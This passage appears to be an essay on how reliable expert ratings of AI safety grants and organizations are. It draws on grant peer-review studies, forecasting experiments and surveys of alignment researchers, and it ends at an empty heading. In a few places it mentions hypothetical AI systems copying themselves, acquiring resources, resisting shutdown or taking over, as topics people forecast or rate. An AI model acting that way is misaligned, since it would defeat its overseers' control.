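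The newest large study, by Hesselberg and colleagues, is more encouraging. It analyzed about 89,000 reviews of 24,690 applications to four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. The funders averaged between three and five reviews per application, which raised the reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, they would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

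The old NSF study fits this range. Its correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 were between averages of about four scores, which implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.27 to 0.33 under the Spearman-Brown formula. Agreement in the mock NIH reviews looks unusually low by comparison.

### Machine learning conferences

Machine learning conferences are closer to AI safety in subject than science grants are, but their reviewers judge finished papers instead of plans. NeurIPS, one of the main ones, ran experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two independent committees reviewed some of the same submissions. *APRES* (2026), a paper on using AI to review and revise papers, reports that the committees reached different accept-or-reject decisions on 25.9% of the shared submissions in 2014 and 23% in 2021.

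The committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, but much of that agreement can come from papers that both rejected. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 24. Each has then accepted 12 papers that the other rejected, nearly half of its choices. Two committees that picked 25 papers at random would disagree about 37 or 38, so these committees do better than chance, but luck still affects which papers get in.

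*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews from many conferences to measure how consistently reviewers rank papers. When one reviewer scores paper A higher than another reviewer scores paper B, scores from a second reviewer of each paper would also put A ahead 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If scores follow a bell curve and ties are rare, this corresponds to a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.34, slightly above the Norwegian funders' figures.

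A funder may be able to use ordinary review scores, rather than a second panel, to estimate how much its decisions depend on the choice of reviewers. *The Review Lottery* (2026) describes a method for doing this and applies it to the machine learning conference ICLR. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated committees disagreed about as often as real committees did at NeurIPS in 2021.

Another option is to have AI systems do the reviewing. *APRES* reports that committees of language models can be significantly more consistent than human committees, although some pairs from different model families agreed less than a random baseline. But models trained on much of the same text may share blind spots. Higher consistency is useful only if the models are reasonably good judges, and the consistency test doesn't measure that.

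### When all the proposals are strong

In many of these studies, reviewers had an unusually hard task. Of the 25 applications in the mock panels, 16 had won funding at the first attempt and the other nine were early versions of projects that NIH later funded, so there were probably few hopeless proposals for reviewers to agree about.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Two reviewers score six proposals out of 10, and they differ by exactly two points every time:

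| Proposal | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Across all six proposals, the variance between proposals is about 6.1 and the variance between reviewers of the same proposal is 2, so the reliability is 6.1 ÷ 8.1, or 0.75. Suppose a funder screens out D, E and F before anyone measures reliability. The reviewers disagree no more than before, but the remaining averages are 8, 8 and 7, which is no more variation than reviewer disagreement alone would produce. The estimated reliability falls to zero, a problem statisticians call restricted range.

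Using real scores, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed that estimates of reviewer reliability can fall to zero when only the best applications are included. They used 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities and 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.34 in the first group and 0.37 in the second. For the average of three reviewers' scores, it was 0.61 and 0.64. When they kept only the best-scoring applications, and these made up less than about 70% of the total, the estimate fell to zero in both groups. They also showed that with only two or three reviewers per proposal, the usual method can give an estimate of zero when the true figure is higher. They object to other researchers' use of the 2018 mock-review result as evidence of "complete arbitrariness" in peer review.

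They are right about that, but restricted range may not explain the whole result. Erosheva and colleagues chose the top applications using the same scores whose reliability they then measured. Choosing them this way forces the remaining averages close together and exaggerates the fall in reliability. The mock reviewers, however, gave new scores to applications that NIH's own reviewers had already judged.

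Suppose three reviewers, each with a reliability of 0.34 across all applications, pick out the top 18%, which is about as selective as Erosheva and colleagues believe the 2018 sample was. If scores follow a bell curve, a rough calculation suggests that new reviewers should still have a reliability of about 0.2 on the selected applications. The 95% confidence interval for the 2018 estimate went up only to 0.14, so something else probably lowered agreement too. Perhaps reviewers took less care because no money depended on the mock scores.

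The two sides also judge agreement by different standards. Erosheva and colleagues count 0.61 as good, following a guideline that sets the range for good agreement at 0.60 to 0.74. Hesselberg and colleagues use a threshold of 0.75 and would call the same figure too low. A donor may find it more useful to know that a reliability of 0.61 caps the correlation between the average score and true quality at about 0.78. Such a score deserves weight, but small differences between proposals' scores mean little.

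Restricted range is a good defense of reviewers who screen out weak proposals, but it is less help to a funder who has to choose among the rest. In the example, the reviewers can tell the funder to avoid D, E and F, but not whether A is better than C. Real reviewers have the same difficulty. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top ones. As Hesselberg and colleagues argue, a decision is unreliable if another set of reviewers would probably reverse it, whatever the reason.

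Scores can also be close together without being informative. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* found very high agreement among the reviewers of a European fellowship program, and suggested that the proposals' high quality might be part of the reason. If nearly every proposal gets a high score, reviewers will seldom differ much, but their scores won't help much in choosing between proposals. Among the four Norwegian funders, reviewers' scores were closest together at the Foundation Dam, but its single-review reliability was the lowest, at 0.18.

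### Should experts agree?

Others defend disagreement among reviewers. Erosheva and colleagues note that funders may deliberately choose reviewers with different expertise. A statistician might give a proposal 3 out of 10 because the sample is too small, while a biologist gives it 8 because the idea is promising. Both could be right. Two statisticians would agree more, and so score higher on reliability, but the second would tell the funder less than the biologist.

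Stephen Cole, one of the team behind the NSF study, later took a similar view in *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*. He attributed low reliability to the lack of consensus at the research frontier of every science, not to a fault in peer review. On this view, a funder who wants reviewers to agree would have to ask them about settled questions, which don't need research.

Hesselberg and colleagues expected reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge to agree more than ordinary panel members, but these experts disagreed about 15% more. They may have noticed difficulties on which informed people differ, or funders may have sent them the hardest applications. Reviewers assigned to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less than other panel members. Differences in how harshly reviewers marked explained little of the disagreement, since correcting for each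 reviewer's usual severity would have reduced it by only about 1.5%.

This makes disagreement easier to defend, but it doesn't make a single score more useful. If the statistician and the biologist have each noticed something real, a donor who sees only one of their scores misses what the other noticed, and the average of 5.5 leaves out both reasons. She would do better to read both reviews.

### How much carries over to AI safety

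Applications for AI safety grants may vary more in quality than those in the mock NIH reviews, because an open call can attract both experienced research teams and people who have misunderstood the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applications, and its reviewers could probably agree about many of the rest. Reliability across such a pool should be fairly high.

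A small donor rarely sees the whole pool of applicants. She is more likely to choose among five or ten organizations that have already won grants from a large funder or a recommendation from someone she trusts. Most of the weakest applicants are already gone, so the ratings she sees will be less reliable for choosing among the rest.

AI safety raters also share fewer standards than NIH reviewers, who are given a common scale and five criteria and presumably agree that curing cancer is worthwhile. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, people disagreed about the value of the whole line of research, and even about how hard one result was to reproduce. If biomedical scientists struggle to agree on a project's significance, people with different theories of where the danger from AI lies will probably find it harder.

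The number of raters makes a large difference. Using the Spearman-Brown formula, the table shows what a panel's average score would be worth if its members agreed as well as reviewers did in three of the grant studies:

| Single-reviewer figure from | 1 rater | 3 raters | 6 raters | 12 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forscher and colleagues (mock NIH reviews) | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues (Research Council of Norway) | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
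| Erosheva and colleagues (actual NIH reviews) | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

SFF had six recommenders in its Main Track in 2025 and 12 in all. Panels of that size look large enough to do fairly well, but the six- and 12-rater columns apply only if each recommender has examined the applicant and formed a separate opinion. The one-rater column is closer to SFF's 2021 round, in which few applicants had more than one recommender look into them. A funder who follows the most enthusiastic judge gives up averaging, the main protection against unreliable scores, so that judge needs to be unusually good.

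A single-rater reliability of 0.2 to 0.35 seems a reasonable guess for judgments of technical quality, since large grant agencies and machine learning conferences get about that. It could easily be lower for judgments of how much an organization reduces risk. At that level of reliability, two organizations are close to tied if one gets a 7 from a single expert and the other gets a 6, but a gap of several points across half a dozen independent raters is worth acting on.

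An AI safety funder could replace this guess with a measurement. SFF's announcements show how much each track recommended for each organization, but those sums don't measure reliability, because they also depend on the tracks' budgets and on how much more money the organization could use. An estimate would need each rater's scores from before any discussion, for rejected as well as successful applicants. SFF's recommenders enter their curves into software before they meet, so SFF may already have much of this data. The recommenders don't share a unit of value, so SFF would have to compare how they ranked the applicants instead of the raw numbers.

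## Telling noise from differences of worldview

SFF's data could show how much its recommenders disagree, but not why. Suppose one recommender gives an organization 8 out of 10 and another gives it 4. The difference could be rater noise if, for example, the second was tired and would have given it a 7 a week later. It could also be worldview disagreement, a stable difference that comes from different beliefs about AI. The first might expect dangerous AI in thirty years and the second in three, and each would repeat their score if asked again.

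Adding raters reduces noise, because individual errors tend to cancel out, but it doesn't resolve a disagreement about worldview. Suppose an organization does theoretical research that needs 20 years to pay off. Raters who think AI will arrive late enough for that give it a 9, and those who expect AI sooner give it a 3. If the panel is evenly divided, the average is 6, which fits neither view. A donor who holds one of these views should use the score that goes with it. The 6 would suit a donor who thinks both equally likely, but only because the panel happens to be split the same way. If three-quarters of the panel expected AI late, the average would rise to 7.5 without the organization being any better.

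### The parts of a score

A simple model divides each score into five parts:

score = overall mean + organization + rater's leniency + stable difference + noise on the day

The stable difference is a rater's lasting opinion of an organization, after adjusting for how generously she rates in general and how much other people like the organization. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each part might contribute to the variance in scores.

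| Part | Share of variance | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | 0.20 | Most raters prefer A to B |
| Rater's leniency | 0.30 | One rater scores everything high |
| Stable difference between raters over an organization | 0.35 | One rater always likes A more than the others do |
| Noise on the day | 0.15 | The same rater gives A a 7 on Monday and a 6 on Friday |

The first share is within the range that the grant studies found for a single reviewer's reliability.

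A rater's leniency doesn't affect the ranking if every rater scores every organization, but if raters score different ones, an organization can lose points by drawing a harsh rater. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, a study of first impressions, notes that a rater who gives high scores may really think well of everything or may just use the scale differently. In AI safety, someone might give every organization a 2 because they think the problem is hopeless, in which case the low scores would reflect a worldview rather than a different use of the scale.

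With 50 raters who all score the same organizations, the reliability of the average is 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.50/50), or 0.95. The raters' stable disagreements are still larger than the differences they agree on, so this figure doesn't mean they are nearly unanimous. The same problem occurs in ratings of faces. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) describes earlier work on attractiveness in which the usual measure of agreement was 0.95, even though personal taste mattered as much as shared taste.

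### Why raters have to answer twice

If each rater scores each organization once, nobody can separate the stable differences from the noise. Together they make up 0.50 of the variance, and the scores would look the same if all of it were noise. The two cases come apart only when the same people rate the same organizations again. The table shows the correlations to expect across organizations:

| | Two different raters | One rater on two occasions |
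|---|---|---|
| Stable differences 0.35, noise 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Stable differences 0, noise 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The 0.79 is (0.20 + 0.35) ÷ 0.70, because a rater's lasting opinions appear in both sets of her scores. The 0.29 is 0.20 ÷ 0.70, because two different raters' scores share only the part due to the organization.

Kramer and colleagues used this method, having students rate 200 photographs twice. Personal and shared taste explained similar amounts of the variation in ratings of attractiveness, trustworthiness and dominance. Researchers who study grant review have rarely asked reviewers to score the same proposals again. As *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* points out, they have mostly studied agreement between reviewers, so their results provide little evidence of how much of the disagreement would remain on a second scoring.

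A stable difference between raters can come from something other than worldview. A rater may like mathematics, have a grudge against a founder, or know something about the team that the others don't. To find out how much of the difference comes from worldview, a funder has to ask raters when they expect advanced AI to arrive and how dangerous they think it will be.

Suppose 0.20 of the 0.35 comes from timelines, and the remaining 0.15 from taste, private knowledge and beliefs the questions didn't cover. Suppose also that the panel consists of two equal camps whose views on timelines push each organization's score equally far in opposite directions. Two raters from the same camp would then have a correlation of (0.20 + 0.20) ÷ 0.70, or 0.57, while two from opposite camps would have a correlation of zero. Each camp would have a fairly consistent view, but a donor who saw only the overall correlation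 of 0.29 might conclude that the raters were careless.

The beliefs might not be the cause, though. Someone who admires an organization may have picked up its timelines along with its newsletter.

### Six researchers and 15 documents

Nobody seems to have done such a study of AI safety organizations, but two small experiments from 2022 give some idea of how noisy individual judgments are. Nuño Sempere ran both for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which builds tools for estimating the value of projects.

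In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers from the effective altruism community compared 15 documents, ranging from an online forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two documents at a time and asked how many times more valuable one was than the other. Each researcher spent an hour or two on this.

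The raters ranked the documents fairly similarly but disagreed greatly about how much more valuable some were than others. Fin Moorhouse's ratings spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude from the least to the most valuable document, a factor of about 130,000. Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6, a factor of about 4 trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

The researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's answers to three comparisons in a row implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another. When he compared those two directly, he said 33 times.

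*Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022) reanalyzed the data with a model that treats each answer as the ratio the rater believes is true, multiplied by a random error. For five of the six researchers, the typical error was a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Leech's was about nine, though it dropped to 2.4 when Moss removed four outlying answers. The large error was odd, because Sempere had thought Leech generally consistent and said Leech had been paying particular attention to consistency. Moss advises raters not to try to be consistent, because someone who works out later answers from earlier ones is no longer giving independent evidence.

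Moss put the overall agreement among the six at 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and was impressed by it. But the documents differed far more than the organizations on a donor's shortlist would, which makes agreement easier. An error of a factor of 2.5 is small compared with a several-thousandfold difference, but it could easily reverse the order of two organizations if one is twice as good as the other.

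This error probably also underestimates rater noise. It measures how much people contradicted themselves in one sitting, so it misses any mood or misunderstanding that lasted the whole session.

The difference in range looks more like a stable disagreement. In the comments, Leech defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between the book *Superintelligence* and a stub wiki article. He argued that the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, covered an issue over 1,000 times less important, and made 1,000 times fewer new points. Another commenter cited an essay arguing that many charities differ by a factor of only 10 to 100. A rater who believed that would presumably give narrower ranges every time. The model above has no separate term for how widely a rater spreads her scores, so this would appear in it as a stable difference between raters.

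Some of the disagreement may have come from the question itself. Sempere says some participants weren't sure what "value" meant. Linch Zhang, who took part, commented that he had very little intuition about the impact of a piece of research unless he had thought about it deeply.

### AI safety grants before and after a discussion

The second experiment, Sempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, is closer to a donor's problem. Six people with some knowledge of AI safety estimated how much good nine grants had done, relative to one another. Four of them had also taken part in the first experiment. (Sempere's list shows only eight grants. The ninth, to Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, appears later in his post.)

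Five of the six made their first estimates by two methods. They used the comparison app, which now accepted ranges instead of single numbers. They also sorted the grants into categories, compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, and compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work.

The two methods should have given similar answers, since the researchers' beliefs about AI were unlikely to change in between. But in 19 of 45 cases, a researcher's two 90% intervals for the same grant didn't overlap, so at least one of them must have missed the true value. That makes at least 19 misses among 90 intervals, when well-judged 90% intervals would miss about nine times. Sempere thought the estimates were generally too narrow, perhaps because some people were estimating an average outcome instead of the range of possible ones.

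This is strong evidence that the way a funder asks the question adds noise to the answers. The amount of noise also varied a lot from person to person. One researcher's intervals failed to overlap for six of the nine grants, while another's failed to overlap for only one. A donor who consulted a single expert would have no way of knowing how consistent that expert's estimates were.

The participants then gave a best guess. About a month later, most of them discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again, and their new estimates mostly agreed. In one researcher's first guess, the largest source of value was a grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI. All six final intervals for that grant overlapped.

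Overlap is an easy test to pass, however. One of those six intervals ran from 0.1 to 1,000, on a scale where each person had about 100 points to divide among the grants, so it would have overlapped with almost any other interval. Another ran from −16 to 54 and a third from 48 to 90, so these two overlapped only between 48 and 54. People also accidentally gave means before the discussion and medians after it, so the two rounds are hard to compare.

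Some of the convergence could come from learning. After the first experiment, Leech predicted that discussion would bring people's estimates closer together, because it is hard to think of every relevant fact alone. If one person knows that a grantee would have found the money elsewhere, the others should lower their estimates when they hear it. But he warned that discussion would help less if some people in the group were more persuasive, more easily led or of higher status than others. The estimates might instead have converged because everyone moved toward the most confident speaker.

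Sempere took the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy. He appealed to a theorem by Robert Aumann, which implies that ideally rational people who know one another's conclusions shouldn't keep disagreeing. The theorem assumes they start with the same prior beliefs, and *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls that assumption problematic. It is especially doubtful here because people with different worldviews may well have started with different priors.

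Sempere suggested having a separate group make its own estimates, then comparing the results. If the two groups talk separately and reach the same answer, they have probably learned something. If each reaches a different consensus, as the mock NIH panels tended to do, conformity is the more likely explanation.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted, so they may have shared much of their outlook from the start. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute instead brought together 22 people because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports the results of this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

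Eleven of the participants were skeptics about AI risk. Nine were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, and two were experts in a relevant field. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Over eight weeks, both groups read, debated online and talked in pairs by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

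They were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small change in the concerned group wasn't all due to the skeptics' arguments. Six people lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. At the end, the average estimate of all 22 participants was about 12%, which was six times the highest estimate among the skeptics and about half the average in the concerned group.

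In a survey at the end, each side summarized the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The gap also wasn't mainly about when AI would become powerful, since both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at about 90%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

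Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct.

### How little the short-term questions explained

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. The organizers turned 33 of about 250 ideas into quick forecasting questions and studied a few in more depth. For each question, people estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

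One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. Learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

That figure is for one question, not all 33. The team didn't ask how people would react to several surprises at once, so it couldn't estimate the combined effect. It may also have missed better questions. Skeptics who start at 0.1% can't expect to move far, because if they thought they had more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, their estimate should already be higher.

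Still, the result makes it doubtful that a funder could settle such disagreements by waiting a few years. Neither camp has a clearly better record so far, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 short-term questions about AI and other risks, which came from an earlier tournament and had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

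The organizers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so they probably differ more than a typical panel of raters. Participants in other adversarial collaborations have been somewhat more flexible. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% found the question complicated.

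### What this means for rating agendas

A rater's score for an agenda depends partly on when she expects transformative AI. Suppose two raters agree that an agenda is worth 2 out of 10 if transformative AI arrives within ten years, because there won't be time to finish the work, and 8 if it arrives later. The first thinks early arrival is 80% likely and gives the agenda 3.2. The second thinks it is 20% likely and gives it 6.8. Their scores differ only because they disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

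A funder could avoid this by asking raters for both conditional scores, the 2 and the 8. Our donor could then weight them by her own forecast. If she thinks early arrival is 90% likely, the agenda scores 2.6 for her, about half the raters' average of 5. Open Philanthropy's advisors nearly gave a conditional score in 2016, when they judged MIRI's work especially unlikely to help if deep learning succeeded soon.

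Rosenberg and colleagues noticed in their own study that people can interpret the same conditional question differently. Told that an AI had resisted being shut down, a worried person might imagine a system fighting off a government, while a skeptic might imagine a harmless case that only technically met the definition. Raters therefore need a description of the scenario as well as a date.

Asking only about dates would also miss much of the disagreement, as the 90% figures from both camps show. Raters should say how likely they think catastrophe is, how hard they expect alignment to be, and how well they expect governments and companies to respond.

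Some kinds of work may appeal to both groups. The question about METR's findings was among the most informative for both, because the skeptics wanted real demonstrations of danger and the concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one. An organization that tests for dangerous abilities could therefore get high ratings from people who otherwise disagree about AI risk. Theoretical alignment research is likely to divide them more.

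When raters disagree because their worldviews differ, a donor can pick the ones whose beliefs about AI are closest to her own, or weight each camp by how likely she thinks it is to be right. SFF has its raters take turns, which also avoids combining their ratings into a meaningless average.

### A study that would settle the split

A funder could measure how much noise and worldview each contribute for AI safety organizations in a few months:

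1. Choose 20 organizations, including some that large funders have rejected, and 24 raters. The raters should include insiders with short and long timelines and some mainstream reviewers.
2. Before naming the organizations, ask the raters for their beliefs about timelines, catastrophe, alignment and the likely response of society.
3. Give everyone the same information about each organization. Have each rater privately score all 20 on how much good another $100,000 would do.
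4. Two months later, have them score the same organizations again in a different order, without seeing their earlier answers.
5. Split the raters into four groups to discuss the organizations separately. A month after that, collect a third set of private scores.

The first two rounds would separate stable differences from noise, and the questions about beliefs would show how much of the stable part correlates with worldview. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* applies this kind of analysis to creativity tests and uses the estimated shares of variance to predict how reliable the scores would be with more or fewer raters. An AI safety funder could do the same before deciding how many people to consult.

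If the gap between rounds is too short, raters will remember their scores and look more consistent than they are. If it is too long, an organization may publish something important or lose its director in the meantime, and a sensible change of mind will look like noise. Asking raters to explain any large change would help distinguish sensible changes from noise.

At 15 minutes per organization, the first two rounds would take 240 hours of the raters' time. Even at $100 an hour, that would cost $24,000, less than many of the grants such ratings inform. The Forecasting Research Institute introduced a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025, so a funder might not have to recruit all the raters itself.

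The third round would test whether raters learn from discussion. If the four groups moved toward the same ranking, and their scores still reflected it a month later, raters would probably have learned from one another. If each group settled on a different favorite, a funder would do better to use the scores from before the discussion.

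## Surveys of alignment researchers and who answers them

A donor who can't wait for such a study can consult existing surveys. Several groups have asked alignment researchers and leaders of AI safety organizations which research areas or problems deserve more money and effort. The answers depend a good deal on who was asked and who replied.

### 105 research areas and 53 experts

The most detailed ranking is in *Expert Survey* by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They divided technical research on AI safety and security into 105 areas and found key publications in each. They invited 515 experts to rate the areas, including the publications' first authors and some co-authors. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of the 515 (10%) rated at least one area. About half of the respondents were academics, and most of the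 others worked in industry or at nonprofits.

For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score of up to 25.

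The threshold for severe harm is low for a donor worried about human extinction. A rater could give the same 5 to an area that might prevent a large industrial accident and to one that might prevent extinction. The two-year limit also counts against slow or expensive work. Better access controls for AI models scored 4.75 for importance, among the highest in the survey, but the area ranked 44th because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

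These were the top seven areas:

| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting what new abilities larger models will have | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
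| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Testing groups of interacting AI systems | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |

All three people who rated the importance of the top area gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its promise score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. With a 3 from that person, it would have scored 18.42 and come sixth. The area that actually came sixth had 16 raters, so if one of them had rated it a point lower, its score would have fallen only to 18.33 and it would have dropped one place. Its raters also agreed closely, which makes its high rating better evidence than the top area's perfect 5.

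Each area received about five ratings on average. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas from the ranking because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. These included every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. One of the 29 was research on keeping AI from concentrating power in a few hands, so its absence from the ranking doesn't mean that experts had a low opinion of it.

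Respondents also chose which areas to rate. O'Brien and colleagues encouraged them to stick to their own specialties, partly hoping that any bias toward their own field would then be similar across areas. They couldn't check this because the survey was anonymous. People usually enter a specialty because they think it is worthwhile, so it isn't surprising that 52 of the 53 respondents scored at least one area 4 or more on both questions. Different people rated different areas, so an area could rank higher because its raters were more generous.

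There is some evidence that respondents weren't just promoting their own fields. The three people who rated research on how neural networks navigate toward a solution during training rated its importance 2 on average. The specialists in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment were also hard on work like their own, but they were judging individual proposals. A specialist can find fault with a colleague's plan and still think the field deserves more money.

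A high average can also hide strong disagreement. Twelve people rated the importance of building AI systems whose safety engineers can verify mathematically, and the average was 3.92. The variance was 2.63, which is possible only if the ratings included both a 1 and a 5. A donor considering an organization in this area would want to know why some people gave low scores.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

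*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a 2024 survey by AE Studio, a company whose work includes alignment research. The company posted the survey on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites popular with people in the field, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. About 125 alignment researchers answered. There was no invitation list, and nobody knows how many others saw the survey without answering, so its response rate can't be calculated.

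Respondents rated how promising they found several broad kinds of alignment research. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what AI systems can and will do, and about interpretability. They were less enthusiastic about getting AI systems to solve alignment themselves, and least enthusiastic about theory. They also predicted how the alignment community would answer and got this order right.

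They were much worse at predicting other opinions. Most didn't expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also thought their colleagues saw alignment research as incompatible with making AI more capable, but most of the sample disagreed with that view. They underestimated how hopeful others were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI.

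This suggests that a donor could rely on a well-connected researcher to tell her which agendas are popular, but should be warier of the same researcher's account of when the field expects AGI. Misjudging the field's timelines could also affect ratings. An advisor who defers to her colleagues might give slow theoretical work a low score because she wrongly believes that they expect AGI within five years.

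However, respondents may have been less mistaken than this implies. When asked about "the alignment community", they might have thought of prominent researchers at AI companies, who could have shorter timelines than the people who answer surveys on a forum. Their predictions would then be right about those researchers, even though they were wrong about the survey sample.

Commenters also disagreed about how well the sample represented the field. One had started the survey but given up because it was long and required answers to questions that didn't interest them. This critic suspected that busy, senior people had done the same, and that a survey from a little-known company would put others off. If so, the respondents would be fairly junior, and the "leaders" among them would run small, informal organizations.

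AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. At least one respondent worked at each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR. The survey took about 15 minutes, so the $40 donation was equivalent to about $160 an hour.

Only one respondent was from OpenAI, but that is weak evidence about how many senior people took part. AE Studio reported that most of the alignment researchers in its sample were under 30 and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, but 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organization. The sample therefore seems to consist largely of real alignment researchers early in their careers, and the field itself may not be so different. AE Studio also reported that stricter rules about whom to count made no statistical difference to its main results, and it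 published the anonymized data so that others could apply their own rules.

AE Studio had a stake in one of its conclusions. It pursues what it calls neglected approaches, which it expected to fall mostly within the unpopular theory category. Respondents said that existing research covered the possibilities poorly and wasn't on track to solve alignment, and AE Studio took this as support for such approaches. The answers are consistent with that reading, but also with the view that the popular agendas need far more people.

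### Leaders at a summit

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed attendees before the event. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the effective altruism movement, runs the summit for leaders in reducing existential risk. The published results cover 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, but don't include how many declined to share them or didn't respond.

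The median attendee put the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The median attendee also saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The organizers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

They also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The clearest result was for AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize power, perhaps to set up a permanent dictatorship. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more effort on this, and the average rating was +0.78.

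The average for takeover by misaligned AI, which much of alignment research tries to prevent, was −0.14, very close to zero. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of the average would be 0.13, so replacing a few attendees could have changed its sign. The average also combined two groups with different views. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more effort on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially toward less.

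Attendees could also choose up to three of 14 fields as most needing significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%. If everyone had made three choices, the average field would have got 21%, so technical research was only moderately below average.

Someone who thought technical research mattered most could still have chosen three other fields because they believed it already had enough money, so its tenth place doesn't show how valuable attendees thought it was. One respondent, commenting on the question about risks, said their answers were mainly about which problems seemed most neglected. Knowing what seems neglected helps a donor decide where to send her next dollar, but the ranking doesn't measure the quality of technical organizations.

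### Did the summit create its own consensus?

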